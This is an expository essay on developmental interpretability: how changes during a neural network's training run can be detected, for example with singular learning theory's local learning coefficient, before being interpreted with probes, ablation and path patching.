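# Detecting Changes in a Neural Network's Training Run Before Interpreting Them

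## Training runs, checkpoints and the tools of interpretability

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It is part of interpretability, which tries to work out what a network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Most interpretability work deals with finished models. Jesse Hoogland and others set out the developmental programme in a 2023 research agenda. One strategy within it is to run a general-purpose measurement over the saved states of a training run, mark the intervals where something changed, and only then do the slow work of finding out what changed. Whether that is a good plan depends on what a training run leaves behind for study and how much effort the slow work takes.

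### Loss, steps and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training begins with random weights. At each step the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the prediction better. The measure of badness is the loss. For a language model with weights $w$ it is

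$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_w(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

the average, over $N$ tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half pays 0.69 nats for it; at nine tenths it pays 0.11.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step, which lets anyone load the model as it was then and run tests on it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops open language models, saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for a single model. Researchers usually study only a sample of the available checkpoints. For Pythia, another family of open models, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*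 (2026) uses steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and then every 10,000 steps to 143,000. This spacing shows early training in more detail than later training. Commercial models can rarely be studied this way. Naomi Saphra, who studies training dynamics, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that even companies that open up a model's internals rarely release intermediate checkpoints.

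A checkpoint is evidence about its own run, but it is a poor substitute for a model trained to completion on fewer tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens, and the checkpoints scored consistently lower.

### Why a smooth curve can contain abrupt events

Training loss usually falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, in a nearly smooth curve, even though particular abilities often arrive much faster. This is possible because the loss is an average over many tokens. Suppose a model quickly acquires an ability that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats. The average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. Many such drops at different times add up to a gentle slope. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld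 and Saphra, 2025) makes the same point with S-shaped curves. The more drops the total combines from different times, the harder each one is to see.

Some abilities appear abruptly only because of how people score them. If a model must get ten tokens in a row right, and its chance on each rises gradually from 0.80 to 0.95, its chance of a perfect answer rises from about 11 to about 60 percent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept that this explains some reported cases but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in the internals of models during single runs.

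### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, and its layers add to these vectors in sequence. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and usually a block that processes each position separately. To update a position, a head computes a query vector there and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to the key's position, meaning that it takes more information from there. Separate weights determine what information the head copies.

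Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analyzed very small attention-only transformers and found a pair of heads that continues repeated sequences. In the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, the correct continuation is C. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position before it and records which token is there. At the last position, the induction head in the second layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by B.

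| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with "preceded by B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | no |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | yes |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |
| 5 | B | preceded by A | no |

Only position 3 matches, so the induction head attends there and copies its token, which raises the probability of C. Neither head can do this alone, because a single head computes its match from the two tokens themselves and has no access to the tokens before them, so one-layer models do not develop the ability. The rule works for any tokens, and Elhage and colleagues tested it on random ones, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

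The two heads and the connection between them make up a circuit: a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### What the tools demand

Behavioral scores are the easiest tool to apply. The researcher chooses inputs that exercise a skill and reduces the model's response to a number. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning, or how much a model gains from earlier text, as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. For single attention heads, it uses a prefix-matching score, which measures on repeated random tokens how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Running such a score on a hundred checkpoints is routine, but designing it is hard and requires knowing what to look for.

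A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input. The researcher must supply labelled examples and choose a layer. In the sequence above, a probe could show that the vector at position 3 contains the information "preceded by B", but not that any later head reads it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and warn against concluding that the model uses the information a probe detects. A probe's failure also does not prove that the information is absent.

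Ablation removes a component to see how the model's performance changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while the models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights dropped to chance. A 3-billion-weight model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm. To use ablation, a researcher needs a list of candidate components and a way to score the damage. Saphra points out in the Quanta Magazine interview that even a clear result leaves some doubt, because a component may interact so strongly with the rest of the model that removing it causes trouble for reasons unrelated to its supposed function.

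Path patching tests one connection instead of a whole component. It needs two inputs, one that calls for the behavior and a corrupted one that does not, such as A B C A B and the same five positions without the repetition. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, gives the procedure:

1. Run the model on both inputs and record the activations.
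2. Run it on the original again, with the sending head's output taken from the corrupted run and all other heads frozen at their original values, and save what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original a last time with only the receiver changed to that saved value, and measure how far the correct answer's score falls.

Freezing the other heads keeps the effect from reaching the receiver indirectly through them. In the induction circuit, the sender would be the previous-token head and the receiver would be the key of the induction head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a formal way to state and test claims about where a behavior is located. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines the simpler method of patching whole components and finds that changing the metric or the way the input is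 corrupted can change the interpretation.

Circuit analysis combines all of this into an account of how the parts produce a behavior. It is slow partly because there are so many connections to test. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which makes 190,080 pairs across 20 checkpoints. Ablation also takes more compute as models grow. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head scales as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ weights, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much at every checkpoint. They had no ablations for their full-scale models.

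Automation makes circuit discovery easier. Barez and colleagues describe a method that scores all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass, using a linear approximation. But *APP* (2025) still describes circuit discovery as computationally intensive, and says automatically found circuits are noisy and may omit components. Researchers also have to pick the behavior, build the input pairs, and work out what each surviving component does. Barez and colleagues report that the resulting circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behavior.

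### How researchers found the induction window

Using a definition of the induction head, Olsson and colleagues scored 34 transformers over the course of training. In-context learning rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1 to 2 percent of the run in large models, and then stayed level. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about one and a half times the probability it otherwise would. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve shows a small bump there. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the bump. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models were better after this window at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at completing "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

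Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, so that a single layer could perform the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Together with the ablations, these results are strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models remained mostly correlational.

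*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a minimal model to 19 quantities and found that three of them, which together make an induction head, drive the fall in loss. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied models of about a billion weights and again found induction early, at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B. However, the heads that carry it out change substantially during the rest of training. Tracing the finished model's induction heads back through training may therefore misdate when the ability first appeared.

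### Phase transition, stage and breakthrough

Olsson and colleagues called their window a "phase change", by analogy with melting ice, and researchers have used such terms loosely ever since. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) states that it uses "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably. In this loose sense, a phase transition is any rapid qualitative change during training.

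The strict sense of "phase transition" comes from statistical physics and Bayesian theory. A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, which shifts as the number of training examples grows. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) define a Bayesian phase transition as a jump of the posterior from one region of weight space to another at a critical number of examples. They call the plateaus and sudden drops in loss during an ordinary training run dynamical transitions, and write that the formal status of these "has remained elusive". They hypothesize that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one, and their supporting evidence comes from a toy model.

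A developmental stage is a period of training that can be long, and change within it may be quite gradual. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places the boundaries between stages at the plateaus of a curve that tracks how freely the weights can vary without changing the loss. In the paper's small language model, the induction circuit forms over two stages, with previous-token heads appearing in one and induction heads in the next, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw a single phase change.

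Kangaslahti and colleagues use "breakthrough" for a sudden drop in loss that accompanies learning a concept. The drop may occur on only a subset of the data, or along only one direction of movement in weight space, while the total loss stays smooth. Breakthroughs need not coincide with the ends of stages, because a breakthrough may affect only one token in a thousand, and a stage can end without a sharp drop in the loss.

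### Two orders of work

Most studies of training runs use hypothesis-driven probing, in which the researcher chooses a skill, builds a test for it, and applies the test to every available checkpoint. In a classroom exercise on puns from Bau Lab, students take eight to ten checkpoints of an OLMo model, check whether each completes "I used to be a banker, but I lost" with "interest", train a probe to tell puns from other sentences, and look for the point where the scores jump. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses the same approach with about 20 checkpoints for each of several open models. The method gives a direct answer, but only about the skills researchers thought to test.

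The opposite order begins with a skill-agnostic detector, a measurement that signals change during training without requiring the researcher to choose a skill or structure to look for. The detector divides the run into flagged intervals, and the researcher then applies probes, ablation and path patching to the checkpoints on either side of a change. But the detector shows only when a change happened, and, as Hoogland and colleagues say of their own detector, the change still has to be interpreted.

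## The argument for detecting change first and interpreting it second

The case for starting with a detector comes from *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda that Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2023. They set three tasks: detect when structural changes happen during training, trace each change to a subset of the weights, and work out how it fits with the computational structures the network already has. People running evaluations or interpretability tools would learn from the results "when and where to look". That would lower the alignment tax, the extra burden of making a system safe. Ideally, developers could also use the results to intervene before a dangerous capability forms, or to stop the run.

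Murfet is a mathematician who works on singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he recalls outlining the idea in mid-2023 by analogy with developmental biology, where researchers explain an organism partly through the steps by which it developed. He calls it "quite a speculative proposal" then, but thought it much less speculative a year later.

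### The 2023 plan

Hoogland and colleagues gave three reasons for building the programme around phase transitions. First, transitions exist, and the formation of induction heads is a leading example. Second, they should be easy to find, because in physics some large-scale quantities diverge at a second-order transition and large-scale order appears. Third, similar transitions may recur across networks, much as every mouse has the same organs in the same arrangement, in which case an explanation of one network would apply to others.

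The physics supports the second reason less well than it appears to. Divergence is a mark of second-order transitions, but a reply in the comments on *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), the launch post of an organization that pursues the agenda, classifies the Bayesian transitions of SLT as first-order. Quantities jump at a first-order transition, and a jump may be just as easy to detect, but someone has to show that it happens in a real training run.

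The plan began with six months of sanity checks on networks that researchers knew to contain structure such as circuits. For each network they would:

1. Detect transitions with a range of measures, including training loss, test loss and two quantities from SLT, and save checkpoints there.
2. Try to sort the weights at each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones (roughly, those that change, those that set the conditions for the change, and the rest).
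3. Do mechanistic interpretability, meaning work on features and circuits, at those checkpoints.
4. Compare the results with the structures in the finished model.

A second phase would build measures that give more detail about what forms in a transition. Starting with known structure makes sense, since otherwise nobody could tell a good flag from a bad one. But success in the first phase would show only that flags coincide with structure researchers can already find, not that flags help them find anything new.

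### The debt to Saphra

A footnote in the agenda acknowledges that studying structure during training is not new, and cites Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Saphra objected to explaining the features of a finished model without asking how they arose. A feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and remain in the model after it has stopped being useful. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) gives the example of neurons that respond to only one output class, which once seemed a promising way to understand a network. Researchers then found that these neurons harm performance, and later work traced them to early training.

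Saphra asked only that researchers take whatever analysis they planned to run on the final checkpoint and also run it on several earlier ones. She describes doing this to examine her coauthors' finding that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. One cluster might have been just an earlier stage of the other, which would mean only that some runs were slower. Checkpoints showed that models near the center of a cluster became more strongly tied to it as training went on, although some other models did cross to the better cluster. She also cautioned that observing training can't establish causal claims, which need interventions.

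When Bogdan Ionut Cirstea raised Saphra's essay in the comments on the agenda, Hoogland answered that the agenda differed mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. In practice, this changes how a researcher chooses checkpoints. In Saphra's approach, the researcher repeats an existing analysis early and late in training, which Saphra says adds very little overhead. Under the agenda, the researcher uses a detector's readings to choose which checkpoints to analyze, which depends on more assumptions.

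### What has to be true

The argument assumes that enough of the network's important structure forms within bounded intervals, that a general measurement responds when it does, and that each change is small enough to interpret by itself. Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the agenda could fail, but these do not match the assumptions one to one.

| Way to fail | What researchers would find | What it undermines |
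|---|---|---|
| Too infrequent | Most important structures build up gradually, with no marked transition | Structure forms in bounded intervals |
| Too frequent | Some part of the weights is almost always in transition | Structure forms in bounded intervals, with quiet stretches between them |
| Too large | Many transitions involve most of the model | Each change is small enough to interpret |
| Too isolated | The structures do not combine into an account of the final model | The wider aim of understanding the whole network |

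Isolated findings would hurt the larger ambition much more than they would hurt triage, because a researcher who wants to know whether something dangerous formed at step 40,000 can use the answer even if it is never connected to other findings. All four failures also concern the transitions themselves, rather than the detector's ability to respond to a real transition.

The working hypothesis was that networks learn enough through transitions for transitions to organize the study of them, not that they learn everything that way. According to *Announcing Timaeus* (October 2023), the strongest critique its writers knew of was still that nobody could say how common transitions were or whether they made a good target.

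Timaeus then revised the hypothesis in a February 2024 progress update. It had found transitions in two small transformers that were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so it began calling them developmental stages. It predicted that enough important structure forms in discrete stages for the approach to be viable.

How detecting change first saves work depends on whether training consists of short transitions or of stages. If short transitions are separated by long quiet stretches, a researcher can skip the quiet stretches. Stages lie end to end and cover the whole run, so the researcher can save work only by looking closely at a few boundaries instead of at every checkpoint. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024) defends focusing on boundaries on the ground that some structure or behavior has finished forming at each one. This seems reasonable for a circuit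 that survives, but it helps less with a structure that forms and disappears within one stage.

The largest transitions are the easiest to detect, and researchers may not need a new detection method for them. The formation of induction heads, for example, already shows up as a bump in the loss. If the structures that matter for safety form in much smaller transitions, a detector has to pick up much weaker signals to find them.

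Singular learning theory (SLT) describes Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior trades accuracy against complexity as the free energy formula specifies. A training run is a single path through weight space, like the path of one particle, and the agenda concedes that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle. It nevertheless conjectures that most so-called phase transitions in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both kinds.

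Triage can work without the full conjecture, as long as some measurement changes when important structure forms and mostly stays stable otherwise. But without the theory, researchers have to show case by case that a measurement behaves this way. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the local learning coefficient (LLC), the main detector from SLT, as largely retrospective, meaning that researchers detect transitions after training and match them to events they already know about. *Announcing Timaeus* also warns that naive probes may fail to detect transitions that exist.

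Hoogland and colleagues cited several signs that learning is local, in response to the worry that transitions are too large to interpret. Models can perform very well even when researchers restrict learning to an extremely low-dimensional subspace of the weights. Classifiers with $k$ categories tend to learn within a slowly moving $k$-dimensional subspace. Pruning, which deletes many of a network's weights, often leaves its performance intact.

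The subspace results support the argument less than they appear to, because a single direction in weight space can have a nonzero entry for every weight in the model, so a change along it may still affect every layer. Pruning results are more relevant, but they show that a network can do without many of its weights, not that each change during training involves only a few. In controlled settings, Barez and colleagues also found that many attention heads developed induction-like behavior gradually, and that their combined effect produced the sharp overall transition. A researcher could date such a transition correctly and still find no component that changed abruptly.

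In the interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland gives an example of a useful signal: readings for separate layers of a small model suggested that information was moving from the first layer to the second. Hoogland says an observation like this "can set you off", but the team still used ablations to verify that heads in the two layers were working together.

### When triage saves work

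Suppose a run has $N$ intervals. Scanning one takes $s$ hours, interpreting one takes $c$ hours, and the detector flags $k$ of them. Then

$$\text{interpret everything} = Nc, \qquad \text{triage} = Ns + kc.$$

The following numbers are invented. With 100 intervals, 1 hour to scan each and 10 flagged, the result depends heavily on the price of interpretation:

| | Interpretation takes 40 hours | Interpretation takes 1 hour |
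|---|---|---|
| Interpret all 100 intervals | 4,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Scan 100, interpret 10 | 100 + 400 = 500 hours | 100 + 10 = 110 hours |

Triage takes less time whenever $c > Ns/(N-k)$, a threshold of about 67 minutes here. So the argument is strongest while interpretation is slow manual work, and automating interpretation would weaken it unless scanning also became faster.

The failures described in the agenda also change these totals. If transitions are too frequent and the detector flags 90 intervals, triage takes 3,700 hours and saves very little time. If transitions are too large, triage can take longer than interpreting only the finished model. For example, if interpreting the whole network takes 400 hours and has to be repeated for every flagged transition, ten transitions take 4,100 hours including the scan, rather than 400.

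That last figure is the more realistic comparison because, as Biderman and colleagues note, most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint. Few people would otherwise have interpreted all 100 intervals, so most of the 3,500 hours that triage saves in the first example would never have been spent. For people who want a history of the run, triage makes producing one practical.

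The formula also leaves out the changes that the detector misses. If it misses $m$ important changes, and each does harm equal to $H$ hours of work, the full cost is

$$Ns + kc + mH.$$

In the 40-hour example, triage is better only while $mH$ is below 3,500 hours. With four missed changes, $H$ must therefore be below 875 hours. That is easily true for a missed spelling rule, but it hardly makes sense to express the loss from missing a tendency to deceive in hours.

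Worse, the scan doesn't estimate $m$. A researcher would have to check some of the unflagged intervals by interpreting them, and a small check is weak evidence. Interpreting nine of the 90 unflagged intervals, chosen at random, would take another 360 hours. If ten of the 90 contained an important change, as many as the detector flagged, the check would still find none of them about one time in three. Even that figure assumes that the researcher recognizes every important change in the intervals they interpret.

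### The comments on the agenda

John Wentworth, commenting as johnswentworth, thought the case for detecting change first was stronger than originally presented. A network changes slowly within a phase, which gives observers time to extrapolate how it will behave. At a transition, that extrapolation quickly fails, so transitions are the points people most need to detect for safety.

This argument makes the "too infrequent" failure less damaging, because even if only a small fraction of structure forms in transitions, that fraction could contain most of the unpleasant surprises. The argument assumes that somebody is measuring the right thing between transitions, since a capability that grows slowly can still go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. It also fits sudden transitions better than the slow stages Timaeus later reported.

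Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could find the conditions for a transition before it happened. He suspected that a network may start to implement an algorithm well before the algorithm is accurate enough to affect performance. A detector that responds only at the end of this process would miss most of it. Murfet replied that training and test performance are lagging indicators, and that in his group's limited experience the learning coefficient responds earlier. He did not know whether it responds early enough to catch a structure when it starts to form. He guessed that the information needed to understand the structure is present at the transition itself, so researchers would not have to rewind the run and watch the structure form step by step.

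There is good evidence for Samin's picture in at least one setting. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. Barez and colleagues describe work on modular arithmetic in which the circuit behind this late jump in performance grew gradually throughout the plateau before it. Murfet could still be right that the jump is a good place to study the finished circuit, but waiting for it would be a poor way to learn that the circuit was coming. Barez and colleagues also write that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can be used to predict a transition.

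Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post for LessWrong's review of 2023, called the agenda one of the most interesting in AI alignment but had what Kosoy called minor reservations. One was that the agenda makes phase transitions the central object of study. SLT might explain generalization (why networks do well on data they were not trained on) whether or not transitions are important, and Kosoy would have given that more weight. Hoogland's 2024 interview with Filan is consistent with this view. He says that researchers can also study the geometry around a single snapshot of a model, and how it shifts with the data, without following training. So the theory could be valuable even if triage by transitions does not work.

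Kosoy's other reservation is that SLT concerns ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, whereas real networks learn step by step through stochastic gradient descent. Kosoy thought the theory was missing an account of how the two are related, as well as an account of what makes neural network architectures special. Without an account of how they are related, a change in an SLT quantity during training is a reason to investigate, but the theory alone cannot guarantee that there is something to find.

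## The local learning coefficient and how it marks stage boundaries

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the main detector from singular learning theory. It measures degeneracy, the extent to which weights can vary without changing the loss, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it and gives a way to estimate it in large networks. The definition is exact, but the estimates researchers compute at checkpoints meet its conditions only loosely, which affects how much they can conclude from a stage boundary based on those estimates.

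### How fast the good weights run out

Suppose the weights $w^*$ are at a local minimum of the loss, so that no nearby weights do better. (The loss here is the average over the whole data distribution, not over a finite training set.) Take a small ball around $w^*$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in it whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As the threshold $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and

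$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m=1$, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$.

With a single weight, volume is length. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ while $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Lowering the threshold $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The second minimum is more degenerate because a larger share of the values around it keep the loss below the threshold as the threshold shrinks.

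When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per weight, the LLC is the sum of their contributions. If each of $d$ weights contributes a term like $w^2$, the LLC is $d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. The loss $(u+v)^2$ has two weights but an LLC of only 1/2, because changing $u$ and $v$ by equal and opposite amounts leaves the loss unchanged. For this reason, researchers often describe the LLC as half the number of effective parameters.

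Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a low LLC as a broad, gently curved basin. The loss $100w^2$ is much steeper than $w^2$, but both have an LLC of 1/2 because the steepness only changes the constant $c$. The LLC can also differ between losses that have the same Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives usually used to measure curvature. For example, the Hessian at the minimum is zero both for $w^4$ and for a loss that doesn't depend on $w$.

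The LLC is also a measure of complexity. Halving the threshold $\epsilon$ adds about $\lambda$ bits to the number needed to specify the weights. But the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model, which need not match what a person would call simple. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that blends two functions, the identity and a random lookup table. The identity has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table 1/16, so the lookup table counts as simpler in this model. They think the example is contrived and that the LLC may match human judgments of simplicity better in real networks. Still, a fall in the LLC during training doesn't prove that a network has found a simpler rule.

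### Watanabe's free energy formula

The LLC matters to a Bayesian learner because it helps to decide which weights the learner comes to favor. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of a region $W$ of weight space is proportional to the integral of $\exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)$ over that region, where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples and $\varphi$ is the prior. The free energy $F_n(W)$ is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who developed SLT, showed that for a region around a minimum $w^*$

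$$F_n(W) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where the last term stands for a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, accuracy counts for more and more as data accumulates.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 nats lower than solution A's, but an LLC higher by 5. Ignoring the smaller terms, B has the lower free energy once $0.01n$ exceeds $5\log n$, at about $n = 4{,}170$ examples.

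| Examples | B's gain in accuracy | B's cost in complexity | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | A, by 24.5 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | B, by 53.9 |

The odds depend exponentially on these differences, so they change abruptly. They are about 100 to 1 in favor of A at 3,640 examples and about 100 to 1 in favor of B at 4,690, although neither solution has changed in between. This is the Bayesian phase transition that SLT predicts, and it gives the LLC a role in explaining why learning might happen in jumps. The crossing point is only approximate, because a difference of 5 in the remainder terms would move it by more than 500 examples.

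In this example the LLC rises at the transition, because the learner moves to a more accurate but more complex solution. Hoogland and colleagues also observed long stretches of training in which the estimated LLC falls. This fits the formula, since a lower LLC at the same loss also lowers the free energy, but they regard a full theoretical account of such stages as an open problem.

### What the formula does not prove about training

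Watanabe's result is about posteriors, so it is subject to Kosoy's reservation about applying SLT to real training. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) likewise treats gradient descent and the posterior as two alternatives for someone with a finite dataset. The $n$ in the formula counts the examples a Bayesian learner has taken into account, not training steps.

The difference matters most at the transition. The posterior can shift its probability from A to B however far apart they are, but gradient descent has to follow a path between them. If a region of high loss separates them, gradient descent may stay at A long after B has become the better choice. It may also move gradually through weights that no Bayesian learner would favor at any $n$.

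Lau and colleagues note that the account of how the LLC biases a model towards some solutions over others is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that something similar holds for gradient descent. The formula also requires technical conditions. One of them, relatively finite variance, holds automatically if the model can represent the true data distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

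So the case for using the LLC on a training run is an analogy, supported by experiments such as Chen and colleagues' on a toy model. Hoogland and colleagues present it that way too. They expect qualitative changes in larger models to be more gradual than the Bayesian jump, but still separated by brief moments of stability. This is a hypothesis about training that the free energy formula does not establish.

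### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space with millions of dimensions, and exact formulas exist for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues start from the free energy formula instead. Ignoring the smaller terms, it rearranges to $\lambda \approx (F_n - nL_n(w^*))/\log n$. The free energy is itself an intractable integral, but Watanabe had found that an average can approximate it. One samples weights from a flattened posterior, in which a factor $\beta = 1/\log n$ reduces the influence of the data, and averages $nL_n(w)$ over the samples. Substituting this gives the estimator

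$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The estimate is the average rise in loss when noise disturbs the weights, multiplied by the scaling factor $n\beta$. The one-weight examples show why this works. For the loss $w^2$, the flattened posterior is proportional to $\exp(-n\beta w^2)$, and the average of $w^2$ under it is $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The same calculation for $w^4$ gives 1/4.

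The samples have to stay near the checkpoint, so Lau and colleagues add a pull back towards it. They conjecture that this leaves the LLC unchanged if the pull has a suitable strength, but have not proved it. To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is essentially gradient descent with added noise:

1. Load the checkpoint $w^*$ and start from there.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient on a small batch of data, and record the loss.
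3. Change the weights by
$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\Big) + \text{noise},$$
where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$. The first term moves the weights downhill and the second pulls them back to the checkpoint.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss levels off, and then for some further steps. This sequence is a chain.
5. Average the losses recorded after the chain has levelled off, usually over several chains, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by $n\beta$.

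If the model is at a very degenerate point, the noise mostly moves the weights in directions that barely raise the loss, so the estimate is low.

Hoogland and colleagues applied this to two small transformers. One is the two-layer language model, with about 3 million weights, in which they found the induction circuit forming over two stages. The other has about 50,000 weights and learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. For the language model they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100. With a large dataset, the theoretical value of $\beta$ requires a step size so small that the gradient overwhelms the noise, so they instead set $n\beta$ to $m/\log m$, where $m$ is the batch size. For batches of 100 this is about 21.7, so an average rise of 0.1 nats in the loss gives an estimate of about 2.2. These estimates are useful for comparing checkpoints,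 but they are not literal counts of effective parameters.

### How the estimates go wrong

The main settings each have a way of ruining the estimate, and correcting one problem tends to bring on another.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | The chain does not spread out in time, and the estimate is too low | The chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or not a number |
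| Pull towards the checkpoint $\gamma$ | The chain escapes to weights with lower loss, and the estimate can turn negative | The pull overwhelms the gradient, and the estimate loses touch with the local geometry |
| Number of steps | The loss is still rising when the chain ends, and the estimate is too low | Only computing time is lost |

Lau and colleagues recommend plotting the loss along the chain to check that it is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings by running a grid on final checkpoints, then tested them on some earlier ones, since settings that work at the end of training can make the chain diverge at earlier checkpoints. They also used the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape.

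Good evidence that the method can work comes from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row and are one of the few cases where the theoretical LLC is known. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million weights. The comparison was slightly loose, because the theoretical value was the smallest LLC among all the best solutions and they tested randomly chosen ones.

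Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this weakness by constructing solutions whose LLC they could calculate exactly. Plain SGLD did worse on this test. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its estimates diverged, and it consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked solutions by LLC more accurately, which matters more than exact values for detecting changes.

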